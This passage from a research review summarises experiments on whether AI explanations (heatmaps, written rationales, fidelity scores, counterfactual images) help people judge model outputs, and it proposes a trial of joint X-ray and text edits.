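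On the greyscale cases, the average rating of the models' ability to recognise colours rose from about 1.7 to 2.2 on a five-point scale when people saw the explanations, and the rating of overall competence rose from about 1.7 to 2.0. The researchers had expected the explanations to reveal the models' colour blindness. Higher ratings for recognising shapes might have been fair, since an explanation can reveal abilities that a wrong answer hides. But the higher colour ratings were not fair, because the models often guessed colours from context. For example, an explanation could mention green trees that the model had received in grey.

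People are in a harder position when they can't see the image at all, as when a blind person asks about a photo. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested whether scores for the quality of an explanation would help. In their example, a model says a photo shows noon, citing a clock and the shadows, when it was really taken in the afternoon. Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model, GPT-4o, confirms (here 0.50). Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other options:

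contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all options

The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98, but it also supports "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness is only 0.57.

In each condition, 30 people made a total of 300 judgments about whether answers were right. On a set of general-knowledge questions about photos, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced over-reliance by 15.4 points. These figures exclude judgments that people marked "unsure".

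The control group saw the explanation without a score, so the experiment measures the value of the score, not of the explanation. Much of the benefit may come from a second opinion by a model that had access to the photo. Changing the score's label to "AI confidence" made little difference, which suggests that people followed the number without needing to know what it measured. The fidelity score compares the explanation with the image, not with the model's reasoning, so an explanation could get a perfect score while citing details the model never used.

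### Making a better decision

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's findings on chest X-rays. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Across all cases, participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions.

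The average combined opposite effects. When the AI was wrong, people with only written explanations were 7.3 points less accurate than people with both kinds and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only heatmaps. Having both kinds helped most when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning mostly correct facts with a right answer or mostly incorrect facts with a wrong one. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But three radiologists had to grade the advice and explanations to identify these cases, and a doctor at work wouldn't know which kind they had.

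A newer experiment had a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description of the patient. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who got the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got just the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

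The 7.2-point difference is the better estimate of the explanation's effect, but it also reflects more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where the advice was equally good in all groups, but this also removed cases where help mattered most.

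They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice barely support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the plain diagnoses. With the list of five, radiologists followed the top suggestion 80.0% of the time.

### Teaching people to recognise birds

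Only a handful of studies have tested counterfactual images on people, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022). Two of the best known taught people to tell bird species apart. Goyal and colleagues trained students of machine learning on nine photos of two species and tested them on five more. Among the 26 participants in their main study, those who saw counterfactual explanations during training did better than those who saw none, but the difference was significant only at the 87% confidence level, short of the usual 95%. In a separate study, accuracy was 72.4% with the explanations and 61.7% without them.

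In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende and colleagues ran a version with 25 crowd workers and 155 pairs of species. Workers studied ten pairs of photos, blurred except for the regions that a counterfactual method had picked out, then classified ten photos without help. They scored 80.5% with the new method, which matches similar parts, 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues' method and 77.4% with a third, SCOUT. On photos chosen because the new method matched parts better there, the scores were 82.1%, 64.3% and 62.8%. This choice of photos exaggerates the gap, as the researchers intended. No group learned without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much workers would have learned from unblurred photos.

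Learning to recognise a bird is also different from learning to judge a classifier, and the workers were asked to name the species, not to predict the classifier's answer. If a classifier identified a seabird by the water behind it, an accurate explanation would show the water. This would teach people little about birds, but they would need to know it before relying on the classifier.

### Why accuracy and trust can come apart

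A faithful explanation can contain more information than anyone can use. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights describe it perfectly, but nobody can read them. A MultiSHAP matrix for 49 patches and a ten-word question is much smaller, but it still has 490 entries. People also find patterns that aren't there, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed when they tried their own task.

Counterfactual images have a similar problem, because people can't always tell which changes matter. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants used such images to work out which features a classifier relied on. The edits slightly changed the background as a side effect, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this wrongly concluded that the background was relevant.

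A clear explanation helps people judge a model only if they know what counts as valid evidence. If a heatmap marks the letters RVS on an X-ray, a radiologist would recognise them as a hospital marker and distrust the model's diagnosis, but a patient might mistake them for a medical finding.

An unfaithful explanation can raise trust because people can't see how the model works, so they compare the explanation with what they know about the world. In Kayser and colleagues' study, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis when it came with a written explanation containing mostly correct facts than when it had no explanation. They also rated the AI with heatmaps as 17% less accurate on average than the one with written explanations, although both used the same classifier.

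Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, also found that people respond favourably to explanations in words. They showed 128 people heatmaps and charts explaining various models' decisions, with and without a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, with the largest increases among people who had the least experience of such charts. The experiment didn't test whether participants understood the models better or trusted the right ones.

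### A trial of joint edits

None of these experiments tested counterfactuals that edit an image and its text together, so there is no direct evidence here that such edits help people. A trial could use classifiers with known reliance, including one that needs both modalities, one that can answer from either, and one that follows a planted shortcut. It would assign people at random to four groups, all of which would see the original X-ray, notes and answer:

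- The first group would see nothing more.
- The second would also see the model's answers for three other patients.
- The third would see three edits that each change only the X-ray or only the notes.
- The fourth would see an edit to the X-ray, an edit to the notes, and both edits together.

The second group matters because every counterfactual is also an extra example of the model's behaviour, and practice examples alone helped the workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study. Comparing the third and fourth groups would isolate the value of the joint edit. This value should be greatest for the classifier that can answer from either the image or the text, because neither edit alone would change its answer.

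All four groups would then be given new patients. They would predict the model's answers after changes to the X-ray, the notes or both, say which of its original answers were wrong, and give their own diagnoses. A fifth group would diagnose the same patients without the model. The participants should be able to read X-rays, since otherwise they might fail only because they don't know what valid evidence looks like.

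If each person made one prediction, a study would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Asking each person for 20 predictions would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of 20, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes.
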